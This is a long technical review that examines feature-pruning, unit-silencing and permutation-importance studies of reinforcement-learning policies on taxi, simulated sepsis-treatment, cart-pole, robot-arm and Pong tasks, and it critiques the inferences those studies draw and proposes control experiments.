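The procedure begins with a query, such as finishing two taxi jobs with probability 1. COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain for that query, and the states of this chain become the data set. There were 12 states for finishing one job and 206 for finishing two. The network then processes every state, and the experimenter records the activation of each neuron, including the input neurons. The link between neurons $i$ and $j$ is the correlation of their activations over all the states:

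$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{Corr}(A_i, A_j) .$$

To turn the graph into a ranking, Gross and Spieker use PageRank, which is best known as a method for ranking web pages. A neuron scores highly if it has strong links to other neurons that also score highly. With $N$ neurons and a constant $d$, typically 0.85, the scores solve

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j} \frac{c_{ij}}{D(j)}\, PR(j), \qquad D(j) = \sum_k c_{jk} .$$

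PageRank distributes each neuron's score among its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. Correlations have no direction, unlike web links, where a page can't raise its score by linking to others. If $d$ were 1, $PR(i)$ proportional to $D(i)$ would solve the equation, so the ranking would order neurons by the sum of their correlations. With $d = 0.85$, it will usually stay close to that order. PageRank also assumes that links aren't negative, but correlations can be, and Gross and Spieker don't explain how they handled negative ones.

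For finishing two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. For finishing one job, they were the fuel level, the x coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs done. Gross and Spieker checked the ranking by pruning these inputs. Pruning the first set lowered the chance of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, and pruning the second set lowered the chance of finishing one job from 1 to 0. They conclude that the ranking correctly identifies highly relevant neurons.

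There are reasons to doubt this even without the pruning results. Correlation measures whether two activations vary together over the listed states, which can happen without either affecting the taxi's decisions. Away from the gas station, the fuel level falls by one at every step, so over a short trip it will correlate with any neuron whose activation steadily rises or falls along the route.

The data for one job are an even weaker basis for ranking the destination and the job count. The first passenger's destination is always the same, and the job count stays at zero until the drop-off, so these inputs can change only if the 12 states include one after the job is complete. If an input never changes, its correlation with another neuron is undefined, because the formula divides by the input's standard deviation, which is zero. If the input differs in just one state, the correlation depends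 only on how unusual the other neuron's activation is in that state. The high rank of these two inputs therefore reflects, at best, the network's activity after the taxi has finished the job.

### Where the 0.25 comes from

The pruned taxi's policy is still deterministic, so the randomness behind the value of 0.25 comes from the environment, which draws the second passenger's pick-up point and destination after the first drop-off. Gross and Spieker take the value as a sign that the taxi "randomly selects" one of four possible destinations, which would match the number but isn't possible for a deterministic policy.

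Suppose the pruned taxi takes every second passenger to the same place. It then succeeds only when the environment happens to draw that place as the destination. Let $q_k$ be the taxi's chance of success when the destination is location $k$, with all four locations equally likely. Then

$$P(\Diamond\, \mathit{jobs\_done} = 2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.25 .$$

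A taxi that actually chose at random would have the same overall probability, but its $q_k$ would be 0.25 for every location. To distinguish the two cases, Storm could compute each $q_k$ from the same chain by starting from the states just after the first drop-off and grouping them by destination.

The simplest explanation for the 0.25 result is that the taxi always drives to one fixed place, but there are others. If the environment draws the pick-up point and the destination independently, there are 16 combinations, and a deterministic taxi in a world without slipping or traffic either always succeeds or always fails in each. A result of 0.25 then means it succeeds in four. The network still receives the pick-up coordinates, so the taxi might drive to a different place for each pick-up point and reach the correct destination in one of the four combinations for that point. It might also succeed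 for all four destinations from one pick-up point, by visiting them in a fixed order with a stop for fuel, and fail from the other three.

With the destination and job-count inputs cut, the network receives zeros for them on every job. The second passenter's inputs then look much like the first's, apart from the pick-up point, the taxi's position and the fuel level. A particularly plausible explanation is therefore that the taxi repeats the end of its first trip and takes everyone to the first passenger's destination. This would give 0.25 if that destination is one of the four locations. Alternatively, the taxi may head for the corner at $(0, 0)$, because the zeros place the destination there. One could tell which happens by logging the pruned taxi's route on the second job.

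If the taxi repeats the first trip, the trained network may have used the job count to determine whether it relied on the destination at all. If the taxi drives to the corner, losing the destination inputs may be enough to explain the damage. Gross and Spieker cut both kinds of input at once, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why the taxi fails its first job

The two pruning results are more informative together than separately. The *no-destination network* lacks the destination and job-count inputs, and the *no-fuel network* lacks the fuel, destination-x and job-count inputs. Gross and Spieker report one probability for each network, and the other two probabilities can be inferred.

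| | No-destination network | No-fuel network |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel level | kept | cut |
| Destination x | cut | cut |
| Destination y | cut | kept |
| Number of jobs done | cut | cut |
| Chance of finishing one job | 1 (inferred) | 0 (reported) |
| Chance of finishing two jobs | 0.25 (reported) | 0 (inferred) |

The no-destination network always delivers its first passenger, even though it has no working destination input. The first job involves no chance, because the taxi's starting point, the passenger and the destination are fixed, and both the policy and the taxi's movements are deterministic. The probability of finishing that job is therefore either 0 or 1. It can't be 0, because the network finishes two jobs with probability 0.25, which requires finishing the first.

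The first trip was the same in every training episode, so the network could learn the route from the taxi's position and the other inputs without using the destination.

The no-fuel network never finishes the same job. It also lacks the job-count and destination-x inputs, but the no-destination network finishes the job without them. The failure is probably due to the missing fuel input, either alone or in combination with another missing input.

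The argument rests on three assumptions:

- *The destination means both coordinates.* Gross and Spieker write only of the passenger's destination when they describe the first test. If they cut just the x coordinate, the two networks differ only in the fuel input, and the case against fuel becomes stronger. If they cut just the y coordinate, the loss of destination x could explain the failure by itself.
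- *The first job involves no chance.* The 12 states for one job fit this, since they could form a single route from start to finish. If there is some chance after all, the no-destination network still finishes the first job at least a quarter of the time, while the no-fuel network never does.
- *Both tests used the same trained policy.* The description of the experiment suggests so. Two separately trained policies could have learned to use different inputs.

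Even under these assumptions, the argument has a small gap, because a half-correct destination could in principle mislead the taxi more than a completely wrong one. The no-fuel network receives the destination's true y coordinate and a false x coordinate of zero, while the no-destination network receives zero for both. If the first destination's y coordinate is zero, a half-correct destination can't be the explanation, because both networks receive the same coordinates.

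The job count is zero throughout the first job, so cutting that input has no effect there, and only the loss of the fuel input, the destination-x input, or both could have caused the failure. Two further runs, one cutting only the fuel input and the other only the destination-x input, would help identify the cause. If the taxi fails its first job without the fuel input but finishes it without the destination-x input, the loss of the fuel input is enough to explain the failure. If it finishes the job in both runs, it fails only when it loses both inputs.

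Losing the fuel input could make the taxi fail a trip it otherwise always completes, for at least two reasons. First, the network reads a permanently empty tank, which may send the taxi to the gas station at the wrong time or keep it there. The trip uses a full tank, so the taxi would run out of fuel if it took a detour without refueling. Second, the policy may have learned to tell the stages of the first trip apart by the fuel level. It has no memory and can't count its steps, but fuel falls by one with each action outside the gas station, so on a fixed route the fuel level tracks the taxi's progress. The policy would need the input in both cases, but would use it to manage fuel only in the first.

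### How well the pruning tests support the ranking

The inferred values weaken Gross and Spieker's conclusion that the ranking picks out the most relevant inputs. The job count ranked among the top inputs for finishing one job. But if the network receives the count without rescaling, pruning it can't change any decision before that job is complete, which makes it irrelevant to the query.

The ranking for two jobs has the opposite fault. It puts the x and y coordinates of the destination and the job count first, and cutting these three inputs leaves a 0.25 chance of finishing both jobs. Cutting the fuel level instead of the y coordinate reduces that chance to zero, because the taxi never gets past its first passenger. Fuel should therefore have ranked near the top.

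Gross and Spieker don't report results for low-ranked inputs, which would be the natural control. If cutting three low-ranked inputs also lowered the chance of success to 0.25 or 0, the drops they report would not support the ranking. In their 2024 study, cutting a pick-up coordinate did no harm, but that result doesn't fill the gap because it involved a single input and probably a different trained policy.

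A full comparison would be quick. Assuming that both destination coordinates were cut, each test removed three of the taxi's ten inputs, so there are 120 possible combinations. COOL-MC took about five seconds to build the chain for a taxi policy in 2022. At that speed, all 120 combinations would take around ten minutes, and the ten single inputs less than one. Some pruned policies may reach more states and take longer, but the full taxi model has fewer than 9,000 states. The results would show whether the combinations that the ranking puts first are among the most damaging.

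The same study also ranks the inputs separately for critical and non-critical states, and pruning could test that ranking too. Gross and Spieker call a state critical if the network's highest and lowest action scores differ by at least 100. Of the 206 states for two jobs, 22 were critical. In those states the top-ranked inputs were the destination and whether a passenger is on board. In the other 184 they were the destination and the taxi's own x coordinate. An experimenter could feed the network a zero for the on-board flag only in critical states, then only in the others, and compare the chances of finishing. Gross and Spieker did not run this experiment. They also built co-activation graphs for a cleaning robot, but pruned none of its inputs.

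The evidence on hidden units is all correlational. The top-ranked neuron for finishing one job was in the first hidden layer, and the one for two jobs was in the third. On average, the second hidden layer ranked highest in both the taxi and the robot, from which Gross and Spieker infer that the network has made most of its decision by then. They also grouped strongly linked neurons, and the groups for one job and for two overlapped by about 97%. But they didn't silence any of the top-ranked hidden units, so it is unknown whether the taxi needs any of them to finish a job.

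## What did pruning reveal about a sepsis treatment policy with optimal results?

Gross cut each of the 47 inputs, one at a time, from a policy that treats simulated sepsis patients. The policy keeps patients alive as often as any policy can in this simulation. The input that mattered most was the amount of intravenous fluid given over four hours. Gross concludes that the policy follows past doses and largely ignores the patient's condition. The pruning result shows that the policy depends on this input, but there are other plausible reasons why it might.

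### The simulated hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the simulation from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped similar blocks into clusters, each of which became a state. Each state has 47 features that describe the average patient in its cluster, including age, blood pressure, laboratory values, organ-failure scores and recent doses. In each block, the policy chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. An episode ends in survival or death.

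Gross's version has 717 states, because it adds an artificial starting state from which patients enter each cluster as often as they did in the records. Of the other 716, which Gross describes as clinical conditions, three only mark the end of an episode. The benchmark's software page, PyPI's *The ICU-Sepsis Environment*, lists state 713 as death and state 714 as survival, and a third state follows both. The policy has a real decision to make only in the remaining 713 conditions.

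The transition probabilities are based on how often each transition occurs in the records. Choudhary and colleagues accept a treatment in a state only if doctors chose it in that state more than 20 times. Any other treatment has the same effect as picking one of the accepted ones at random. This avoids making up outcomes for treatments that doctors rarely tried, but it also means the simulation contains no truly reckless doses.

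Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to draw conclusions about real patients, and Gross repeats the warning. For example, an optimal policy in the simulation may change the vasopressor dose abruptly from one block to the next, which in a real patient can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

### A policy trained by imitation

Gross first had Storm compute an optimal policy for the full model, stored as a table with one action for each state. A network with four layers of 512 neurons then learned to reproduce the table's action from the state's 47 features. In a second phase, Gross trained the network by reinforcement learning for 25,000 episodes under a *shield*, a program that checks every action before it takes effect. If the network chose a non-optimal action, the shield replaced it with a randomly selected optimal one.

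The second phase probably taught the network little about which treatments work. The simulated patient received an optimal treatment whatever the network proposed, so the expected chance of survival was always the same. Discounting made quick recoveries worth slightly more, but this could at most have taught the network to prefer some optimal actions over others. The network's skill therefore comes mainly from imitating the table, which Storm computed from state numbers and transition probabilities, without using any clinical features. To imitate the table, a network only has to recognise each state and output the matching action.

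The trained policy's survival probability is 0.8751, and verification with Storm confirmed that no policy can do better. The policy recommends no treatment in 32.4% of states, the highest fluid level without vasopressors in 20.4%, and the second-highest without vasopressors in 14.9%. About 22% of patients survive without the policy ever recommending treatment.

### Reading a fall against the best and worst policies

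Gross recomputed the survival probability after each cut. Cutting `input_4hourly`, the fluid dose, caused the largest fall. Gross shows the falls as bars in a chart and doesn't state their sizes in the text, but the model limits how large they can be. Storm can also search for the policy with the lowest survival probability, which turns out to be 0.633. The most that any pruning can cost is therefore

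$$0.8751 - 0.633 = 0.2421 .$$

Dividing a fall by this amount gives the share of the possible loss that it represents:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{pruned}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\min}} .$$

A fall of 0.05 from a survival probability of 0.8751 is larger than it looks, because it's about 21% of the most the policy could lose. Measuring the fall this way makes no difference in the taxi task. A taxi that never picks anyone up finishes its jobs with probability 0, so a fall from 1 to 0.25 is a loss of three quarters either way.

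The worst policy is an extreme point of comparison, because a policy has to know a lot about its patients to harm them that reliably. It must find the most damaging accepted treatment in state after state. A network that has lost its bearings is more likely to resemble one that chooses at random, and Choudhary and colleagues put random treatment at 0.78:

| Policy | Survival probability | Distance below the best |
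|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.8751 | 0 |
| Doctors' decisions, estimated from the records | 0.78 | about 0.095 |
| Random treatment | 0.78 | about 0.095 |
| Worst possible | 0.633 | 0.242 |

A fall of 0.05 is more than half of what the policy gained over random treatment by telling patients apart. The rule for treatments outside the accepted set also pulls a damaged network's score towards the random value, because it gives each of those treatments the average effect of the accepted ones. Where doctors' records leave only one accepted treatment, all 25 choices have the same effect, so pruning can do no harm there. A pruned network that scored well below 0.78 would be making systematically bad choices, which is worse than ignoring the patient.

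The survival probabilities under the best possible policy and under random treatment both depend on how the simulation was built. When Choudhary and colleagues made a version that accepts treatments seen more than five times, instead of more than 20, the best possible survival probability rose to 0.96 and the probability under random treatment dropped to 0.74. They suspect that policies in this version exploit rare treatments that happened to turn out well. The same fall of 0.05 would mean something different in this version.

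The range of possible results also depends on the query. Gross computed the probability of surviving without entering the quarter of states with the worst organ-failure scores. It ranges from 0.2986 under the worst policy to 0.4667 under the best, so the choice of policy can change it by at most 0.1681.

Like the taxi's 0.25, a single survival probability can hide wide variation. A fall of 0.05 could mean that every patient's chance of survival dropped by five percentage points, or that a fifth of patients lost 25 points each and the rest lost nothing. Separate results for each arrival state would distinguish these cases.

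### Shuffling the input instead of cutting it

Gross checked the pruning result with permutation importance, here by shuffling one feature's values among the states and measuring how the policy's choice of action changes. With $K$ shuffled values $v_1, \dots, v_K$, a simple score for feature $i$ in state $s$ is

$$I_i(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(s_{i \to v_k}) \neq \pi(s)\bigr] ,$$

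where $s_{i \to v_k}$ is the state with its $i$-th feature replaced by $v_k$, and the bracket counts 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of states, or about 670 of the 717.

One objection to the pruning result is that the constant zero could be an unusual value that disturbs the network even if it normally makes little use of the input. Shuffling rules this out because it uses only doses that occur in other states, and the fluid dose still ranked first. Shuffling also measures a change in actions, whereas pruning measures a change in survival.

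In other respects, the methods are too similar for their agreement to confirm much. Both overwrite the same input of the same network, and both combine one patient's fluid dose with another patient's blood pressure and laboratory values, which can produce combinations unlike any in training. Their agreement is good evidence that the network responds strongly to the dose, but it doesn't show what the network uses the dose for.

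The ranking also doesn't show how far ahead the top feature is. The fluid dose could rank first in a state by changing the action in 30% of shuffles while each of the other 46 features changes it in 25%. Without the sizes of the scores, the ranking doesn't support Gross's statement that the policy "relies almost entirely on prior dosing history". Gross adds that every patient reaches a state in which the dose ranks first. This is unsurprising, because the dose ranks first in 93.4% of states and a single such state in a patient's whole stay satisfies the query.

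### Does the policy follow past doses?

Gross suggests that the policy has learned a simple rule, such as continuing or adjusting the patient's last dose. Past doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the simulation. In a hospital where they aren't, such a rule could fail, and this risk would not be visible in the optimal survival probability. The concern is reasonable, but whether the policy uses such a rule depends on how its inputs were prepared and what the dose represents.

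The scale of the inputs is one possible source of error. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) describes in detail the procedure that the benchmark follows. Before clustering, Komorowski rescaled the normally distributed variables to a common range. Where a variable had a long tail of high values, he took logarithms before rescaling. Choudhary and colleagues supply the cluster averages in this rescaled form. Gross doesn't say whether the network received them that way or in their original units.

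If the inputs were rescaled, they had comparable ranges, and zero meant roughly an average dose. If they were left in their original units, zero meant no fluid, which is also an ordinary value, since patients received none in 23% of the blocks. But a dose of several hundred millilitres would then enter the network alongside a ventilation flag of 0 or 1, and cutting the dose could do more damage because of its units. The units are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fluid balance since admission would usually be even larger, and cutting it didn't cause the largest fall.

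More seriously, the past dose may help the network distinguish between the 713 conditions. Suppose three states differ only in the past dose, which is none, low or high. One network recommends the same dose again. Another recommends a high dose after none, none after a low dose, and a low dose after a high one, because those happen to be the entries in its table. Only the first network tends to repeat the past dose. With the dose input cut, both networks treat every patient as one who received no fluid, and both change their action in two of the three states. Shuffling the doses also changes their actions equally often, so neither test can distinguish a tendency to repeat doses from a lookup table.

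Komorowski's work gives some reason to take this seriously. In a second hospital database, Komorowski deleted half the values of one variable at a time and checked how many records were still assigned to the right cluster. Of 46 variables, the four-hourly fluid dose had the second-largest effect, behind total fluid output. This shows that the dose carries a lot of information about a patient's state, but the test was of the clustering method, and Gross's network may recognise states in other ways.

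The policy's inputs also never include the dose it last gave, because they come from the table of cluster averages. If the policy gives a patient the maximum amount of fluid and the patient moves to another cluster, the fluid input becomes the average dose in that cluster's records. So the policy can't continue its own treatment. At most, it can continue what doctors typically gave patients in that cluster.

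The input may not describe a past dose. Gross defines it as the total from the previous four-hour window. Komorowski lists it as the *current* intake over four hours, and defines the fluid part of an action as the volume given over each four-hour period. If the two cover the same period, the input nearly reveals what the doctors did. In a cluster of patients receiving a lot of fluid, a lot of fluid would be the usual treatment and therefore an accepted one. The network would need the input to determine which treatments the benchmark accepts in that state, so its reliance on the dose would be a side effect of how the states were defined. Komorowski does not explicitly say that the two periods coincide, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

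### Experiments that could decide

Checking whether the input and the action share a time window doesn't require a neural network. The benchmark's public files contain the average dose for each state and the list of accepted treatments. If states with high doses almost always have high fluid levels among their accepted treatments, the input and the action may well share a window, though doctors who tend to repeat a dose would produce a similar pattern. The timestamps in the code that prepares the patient records would show whether the windows are the same.

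An experimenter could test whether the dose mainly serves to recognise states by shuffling the table of optimal actions among the states and training new networks to imitate the shuffled table. These networks would still have to tell the states apart, but the table would no longer relate dose to treatment in any sensible way. If the dose still ranked first in permutation importance, its usefulness for recognising states could explain the original ranking. If it dropped to the middle of the list, the original network had probably learned something about dosing. Survival would be a poor measure because a shuffled table is not a good treatment plan.

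Varying the dose input should also show directly whether the network tends to continue earlier doses. For each state, the experimenter would give the original network a series of rising doses, keep the other inputs fixed, and record the fluid level it recommends. If the network tends to continue earlier doses, the recommended level will rise with the dose. If the level jumps up and down instead, the network is more likely using the dose to look up an action.

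An experimenter could test Gross's stronger claim, that the policy relies almost entirely on dosing history, by doing the reverse of feature pruning. They would keep each state's inputs for fluids and vasopressors and replace its other inputs with those of another state, using one fixed shuffle so that the policy stays deterministic. If survival stayed close to 0.8751, Gross would be right that the patient's condition hardly matters to this policy. A fall towards 0.78 would count against the claim, but less decisively, because the mismatched inputs could themselves disrupt the network's decisions.

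All of these tests should cover several networks, because Gross pruned only one trained network, and another that imitates the same table equally well might depend on different inputs. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found that another deep reinforcement learning method for sepsis treatment was sensitive to algorithmic choices. The imitation phase took only 65 passes over a few hundred states, so training a few dozen more networks that way would take little compute.

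## How does removing a hidden unit differ from removing an input?

The taxi, platelet and sepsis results for single features all come from cutting inputs, which has the same effect as feeding the network a zero for that feature. Silencing a hidden unit changes one value partway through the calculation, while the network still receives the true value of every feature. Usually, no change to the inputs would have the same effect.

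### A fuel detector with a missing part

The rule for driving on, built with Gross's recipe, used a pair of hidden units to detect whether the taxi had enough fuel. One such pair is enough to show the difference. To detect whether a taxi has at least three units of fuel $f$, the network computes

$$u = \mathrm{relu}(f - 2), \qquad v = \mathrm{relu}(f - 3), \qquad \text{detector} = u - v .$$

With five units of fuel, $u$ is 3 and $v$ is 2, so the detector's output is 1. Silencing $v$ raises the output to 3, and silencing $u$ lowers it to −2. Cutting the fuel input makes the output 0, which means "low fuel".

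| Fuel | Intact | $v$ silenced | $u$ silenced | Fuel input cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | −7 | 0 |

An output of 0 is normal for this detector, and later layers respond to it as they would to a nearly empty tank. The intact detector never outputs 3 or −2. No fuel level makes $u$ equal 3 while $v$ equals 0, so silencing $v$ puts the network in a condition that no observation could produce.

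Silencing $v$ also leaves the fuel reading in the network. The output now rises from 1 at three units of fuel to 8 at ten, so it contains more detail about the fuel level than before, but the weights in the next layer suit a value of 0 or 1. Removing a unit that carries a feature therefore differs from hiding the feature.

How much this matters depends on what the network does with the detector. Suppose the detector's output is the score for driving on. Heading for the gas station always scores 0.5, and dropping off the passenger scores 2 at the destination and is impossible elsewhere. The intact taxi drives on when it has enough fuel, refuels when it doesn't, and drops off the passenger on arrival. With the fuel input cut, it heads for the gas station everywhere except at the destination. Silencing $u$ leads to the same decisions as cutting the input. Silencing $v$ doesn't change the intact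 taxi's decisions on the road, but a taxi that arrives with five or more units of fuel drives past its destination, because driving on now scores at least 3. If dropping off scored 10 instead of 2, silencing $v$ wouldn't change any decisions.

An experimenter who saw the taxi miss its destination might conclude that $v$ helps it recognise destinations. In fact $v$ responds only to fuel.

The detector's output still depends on the fuel level if $v$ is held at its average instead of zero. If all fuel levels from 0 to 10 are equally common, the average of $v$ is about 2.5. The detector's output is then about 0.5 with five units of fuel and 5.5 with ten. To hide the fuel level, the experimenter has to fix both $u$ and $v$. In a trained taxi network, most first-layer units have weights from all ten features, so hiding the fuel level this way would mean fixing nearly the whole layer of 512 units,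 which would also hide the other nine features.

For a unit in the last hidden layer, it's possible to calculate exactly when silencing it changes the policy's choice. Let $h_m$ be the unit's activation and $w_{am}$ its weight to the score of action $a$. Silencing the unit lowers each score $N_a$ by $w_{am} h_m$, so action $b$ overtakes action $a$ if

$$(w_{am} - w_{bm})\, h_m > N_a - N_b .$$

A strongly active unit can have no effect on which action the policy chooses if it has the same weight to every action, since it then raises or lowers all the scores equally. When two scores are close, even a weakly active unit can change the choice.

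### Blocks of units in control tasks

The earliest experiments removed hidden units in groups. Lillian and colleagues trained five networks to guide a robot's metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided the layer before the outputs into ten groups of units and removed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in one direction, whichever image of the wire the network received, but none completely destroyed the network's ability to make a particular movement. The team took the shifts as a sign that different parts of the layer have different functions, as in the brain.

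Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so removing one unit from the last hidden layer can shift a given output in only one direction, determined by the sign of one weight. Removing a group of units can shift the output in either direction, but mostly in one if a few large weights dominate. Lillian and colleagues compared the networks' outputs on a fixed set of 24 images but did not run the damaged networks on the robot, so the results don't show whether the robot could still have followed the wire.

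In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen trained policies for three tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum that has no cart, and balancing a pole on a cart without having to swing it up. Each policy network had a layer of 400 hidden units followed by a layer of 300. They silenced blocks of neighbouring units, from 5% to 90% of a layer, and moved each block along the layer ten units at a time. They then ran the damaged policies on the tasks and measured the return.

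| Task | Units silenced in the layer of 400 | Units silenced in the layer of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, swing-up | slow, steady decline | sharp fall even with small blocks |
| Pendulum, swing-up | slow, steady decline | little effect up to a third of the layer |
| Cart and pole, balance only | generally no effect up to half of the layer | sharp fall even with small blocks |

Meyes and colleagues point out that the early layer mattered in the two tasks with a swing-up, and the late layer mattered in the two tasks with a cart. They suggest that the early layer represents how to swing up the pole and the late layer represents how to control the cart.

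That fits the table, but three tasks are too few to test it. In each layer, two tasks gave similar results and one stood out, and almost any such pattern could have been explained neatly. If the full task had stood out, for example, the explanation could have been that the layer combines the two skills. The networks were also trained separately, and different networks need not develop the same skill in the same layer. Training several policies per task would show whether the pattern holds. Meyes and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other networks and tasks.

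Layer normalisation could account for part of the contrast. Both hidden layers used it to rescale their values to a standard average and spread. If the rescaling came before the ReLU, as is common, it would have amplified the signals reaching the late layer after half of the early layer was silenced, partly making up for the missing units. Nothing amplifies the signals between the late layer and the action. This could explain why the balancing policy tolerated losing half of its early layer but not a small part of its late one. It doesn't explain why the pendulum policy tolerated losses in its late layer well.

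The most detailed results come from the smallest blocks, which cover 5% of a layer, or 20 units in the early layer of the cart-and-pole swing-up policy. Silencing either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the policy fail, while silencing almost any other block of this size left the return close to that of the intact policy. The blocks moved ten units at a time, so every unit from 100 to 119 was also in either the block from 90 to 109 or the block from 110 to 129. If neither of those blocks caused a failure when silenced alone, the failure probably came from losing units in both halves of the group together rather than from losing any single unit.

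Meyes and colleagues tried to explain the failures by how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the policy's actions. They expected failures to come with unusually strong correlations, and found them after silencing units 100 to 119. After silencing units 270 to 289, however, the correlations were unusually weak, so the researchers extended their hypothesis to cover both extremes. A simpler reading is that the correlations changed because the policy failed. Meyes and colleagues calculated them from the damaged policy's episodes, and a policy that keeps dropping the pole encounters different situations from one that balances it.

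Some removals raised the return, both in the early layer during the swing-up tasks and in the late layer of the pendulum policy. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units compete and that removing one side resolves the conflict. This is possible, but they removed dozens of blocks and appear to have recorded only one episode for each. If the starting position varied between episodes, some removals would have beaten the intact policy by luck. Retesting the best ones from many starting positions would show whether the gains were real.

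The return also understates some failures. Two of the damaged swing-up policies still earned about half the normal return. Both swung the pole up and balanced it briefly before dropping it. One then tried again, while the other left the pole spinning at high speed for the rest of the episode. If the task is to keep the pole upright until the end, both policies failed completely.

### Single filters in a robot's vision

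In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) removed one part at a time and measured how often the policy succeeded. Their policies controlled two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, which had to reach a target visible only through a camera. Some policies were trained with domain randomisation, which constantly changes the scene's colours and textures to prepare robots for the variety of the real world. Some policies also received readings from the arm's joints.

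The networks processed images with filters, each of which detects the same small pattern at every position. Dai and colleagues silenced a filter everywhere at once and counted it as one unit, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had done for image classifiers. They tested each damaged policy on a fixed grid of targets, 80 for Fetch and 125 for Jaco, with 20 time steps to reach each one.

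Silencing a single filter hardly affected the Fetch policies. The effect varied more among the Jaco policies, which had a harder task. Silencing a few filters in the first layer caused most of the damage, while the filters in the second layer differed less in importance. Dai and colleagues had expected policies trained with randomised visuals to depend less on any single filter, but the results did not support this.

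The experimenters searched for an image that would activate one filter as strongly as possible and got an almost black picture, which suggested that the filter did nothing. Silencing it nevertheless lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%, a loss of 11 targets out of 125. They attribute the filter to the Jaco agent trained with randomised visuals and joint readings, but such agents averaged 99% on the standard test, so the 81% may come from another agent or from a test with noisy images.

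Dai and colleagues conclude that one can't judge a filter's importance from its preferred image. That seems right, but a filter can be important without detecting anything in the scene. A filter that responds to no particular pattern can still output the same positive number everywhere because of its bias, and later layers may depend on that number. Setting the output to zero would then disturb the policy without removing any information about the target.

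The experimenters guarded against this problem when they tested whether the policies needed their memory, which carried information from one time step to the next. They held the memory constant at its average value instead of zero because a network might have learned to use it as a fixed offset. Setting it to zero would then do harm even if the policy never used it to remember anything. The success rate of the Jaco policies with joint readings fell from 99% to 75% if they had trained with randomised visuals, but only from 99.5% to 94% if they hadn't. Because the average preserves any fixed offset, these falls are better evidence that the policies used changes in the memory than falls from a test with zeros would have been.

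The same test would work for the filter with the black picture. If the success rate stayed at 81% with the filter's output fixed at its average, the policy would need only that constant value from the filter. If the rate fell to 72% again, the policy would probably be using what the filter detects.

Some removals improved performance here too, but only when the intact policy was doing less well than it could. This happened mainly in conditions it hadn't trained for, such as images with added noise. A filter that helps with clean images may pass on mostly noise when images are noisy, so the policy may do better without it.

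### One unit in a Pong policy

A policy that uses only a few hidden units should be easier to interpret. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such policies by training Atari agents whose image filters kept their random starting values while the later layers learned. The filters turned the screen into 3,136 numbers, which fed two successive layers of 64 hidden units each. Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation was above 0.01.

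In one Pong policy, only three of the 64 units in the first trained layer (42, 47 and 54) were active. The policy's average score was +19.4. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's in a game to 21, so it ranges from −21 to +21. Silencing unit 54 lowered the average to +7.4.

Norton calls this decline catastrophic, but a score of +7.4 corresponds to winning by 21 points to about 14. If the task is to win the game, the damaged policy may still complete it every time, though the average alone doesn't show how many games it won.

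The fall surprised Norton because unit 54 seemed to have little to do with choosing actions. The Fisher ratio compares how much a unit's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. The ratio was 0.014 for unit 54, against 0.724 and 0.801 for the other two units.

Norton's explanation is that unit 54 encodes value. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a network with two outputs, one that scores each action and a value output that estimates future reward. Both outputs drew on the same hidden layers, and unit 54's activation had a correlation of 0.516 with the reward estimate. On this account, unit 54 mainly supports that estimate, while units 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action.

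This explanation can't account for the lost points. During training, the value output helps to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During the test, the policy took the action with the highest score, and the value output had no influence on the game. Silencing unit 54 must therefore have lost points by changing the action scores.

Unit 54 may have formed because it helped the value output predict rewards, although by the end of training the action scores depended on it too. The two outputs commonly share layers. In Stable-Baselines3, software that Norton used, they share the part of the network that extracts features by default, according to its *Policy Networks* documentation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two outputs need related but different features and can interfere with each other when they share a representation. *Studying the Interplay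 Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the two parts of the network specialise in different information once they are separated.

The evidence that it specialises in value is also weak. Unit 42, which Norton assigns to choosing actions, had almost the same correlation with the value estimate (0.513). Norton adds that the three units together explain 99.3% of the variation in the estimate. But the later layers get nearly all their information about the screen from these three units, so a flexible enough predictor should be able to reconstruct any of the network's outputs from them, including the action scores.

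A unit with a low Fisher ratio can still matter a lot for choosing actions, because the ratio is calculated for one unit at a time, while a decision can depend on a comparison between units. Suppose one unit represents the height of the paddle and another the height of the ball, and the policy moves up when the ball is higher. If the ball is equally likely to be just above or just below the paddle, wherever the paddle is, the paddle's average height is the same for both actions, so the paddle unit has a Fisher ratio of zero. But if that unit is removed, the network compares the ball's height with zero and always moves up.

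Unit 54 could also matter as an offset, like the filter with the black picture. If its activation usually stays close to some large value, the next layer may depend mostly on that value. If the unit were held at its average, a score near +19 would point to an offset, and a score near +7 would mean that the policy depends on changes in the unit's activation. Norton gives no results for silencing unit 42 or 47 alone, so it's also unclear whether a loss of 12 points is large for a unit in this network.

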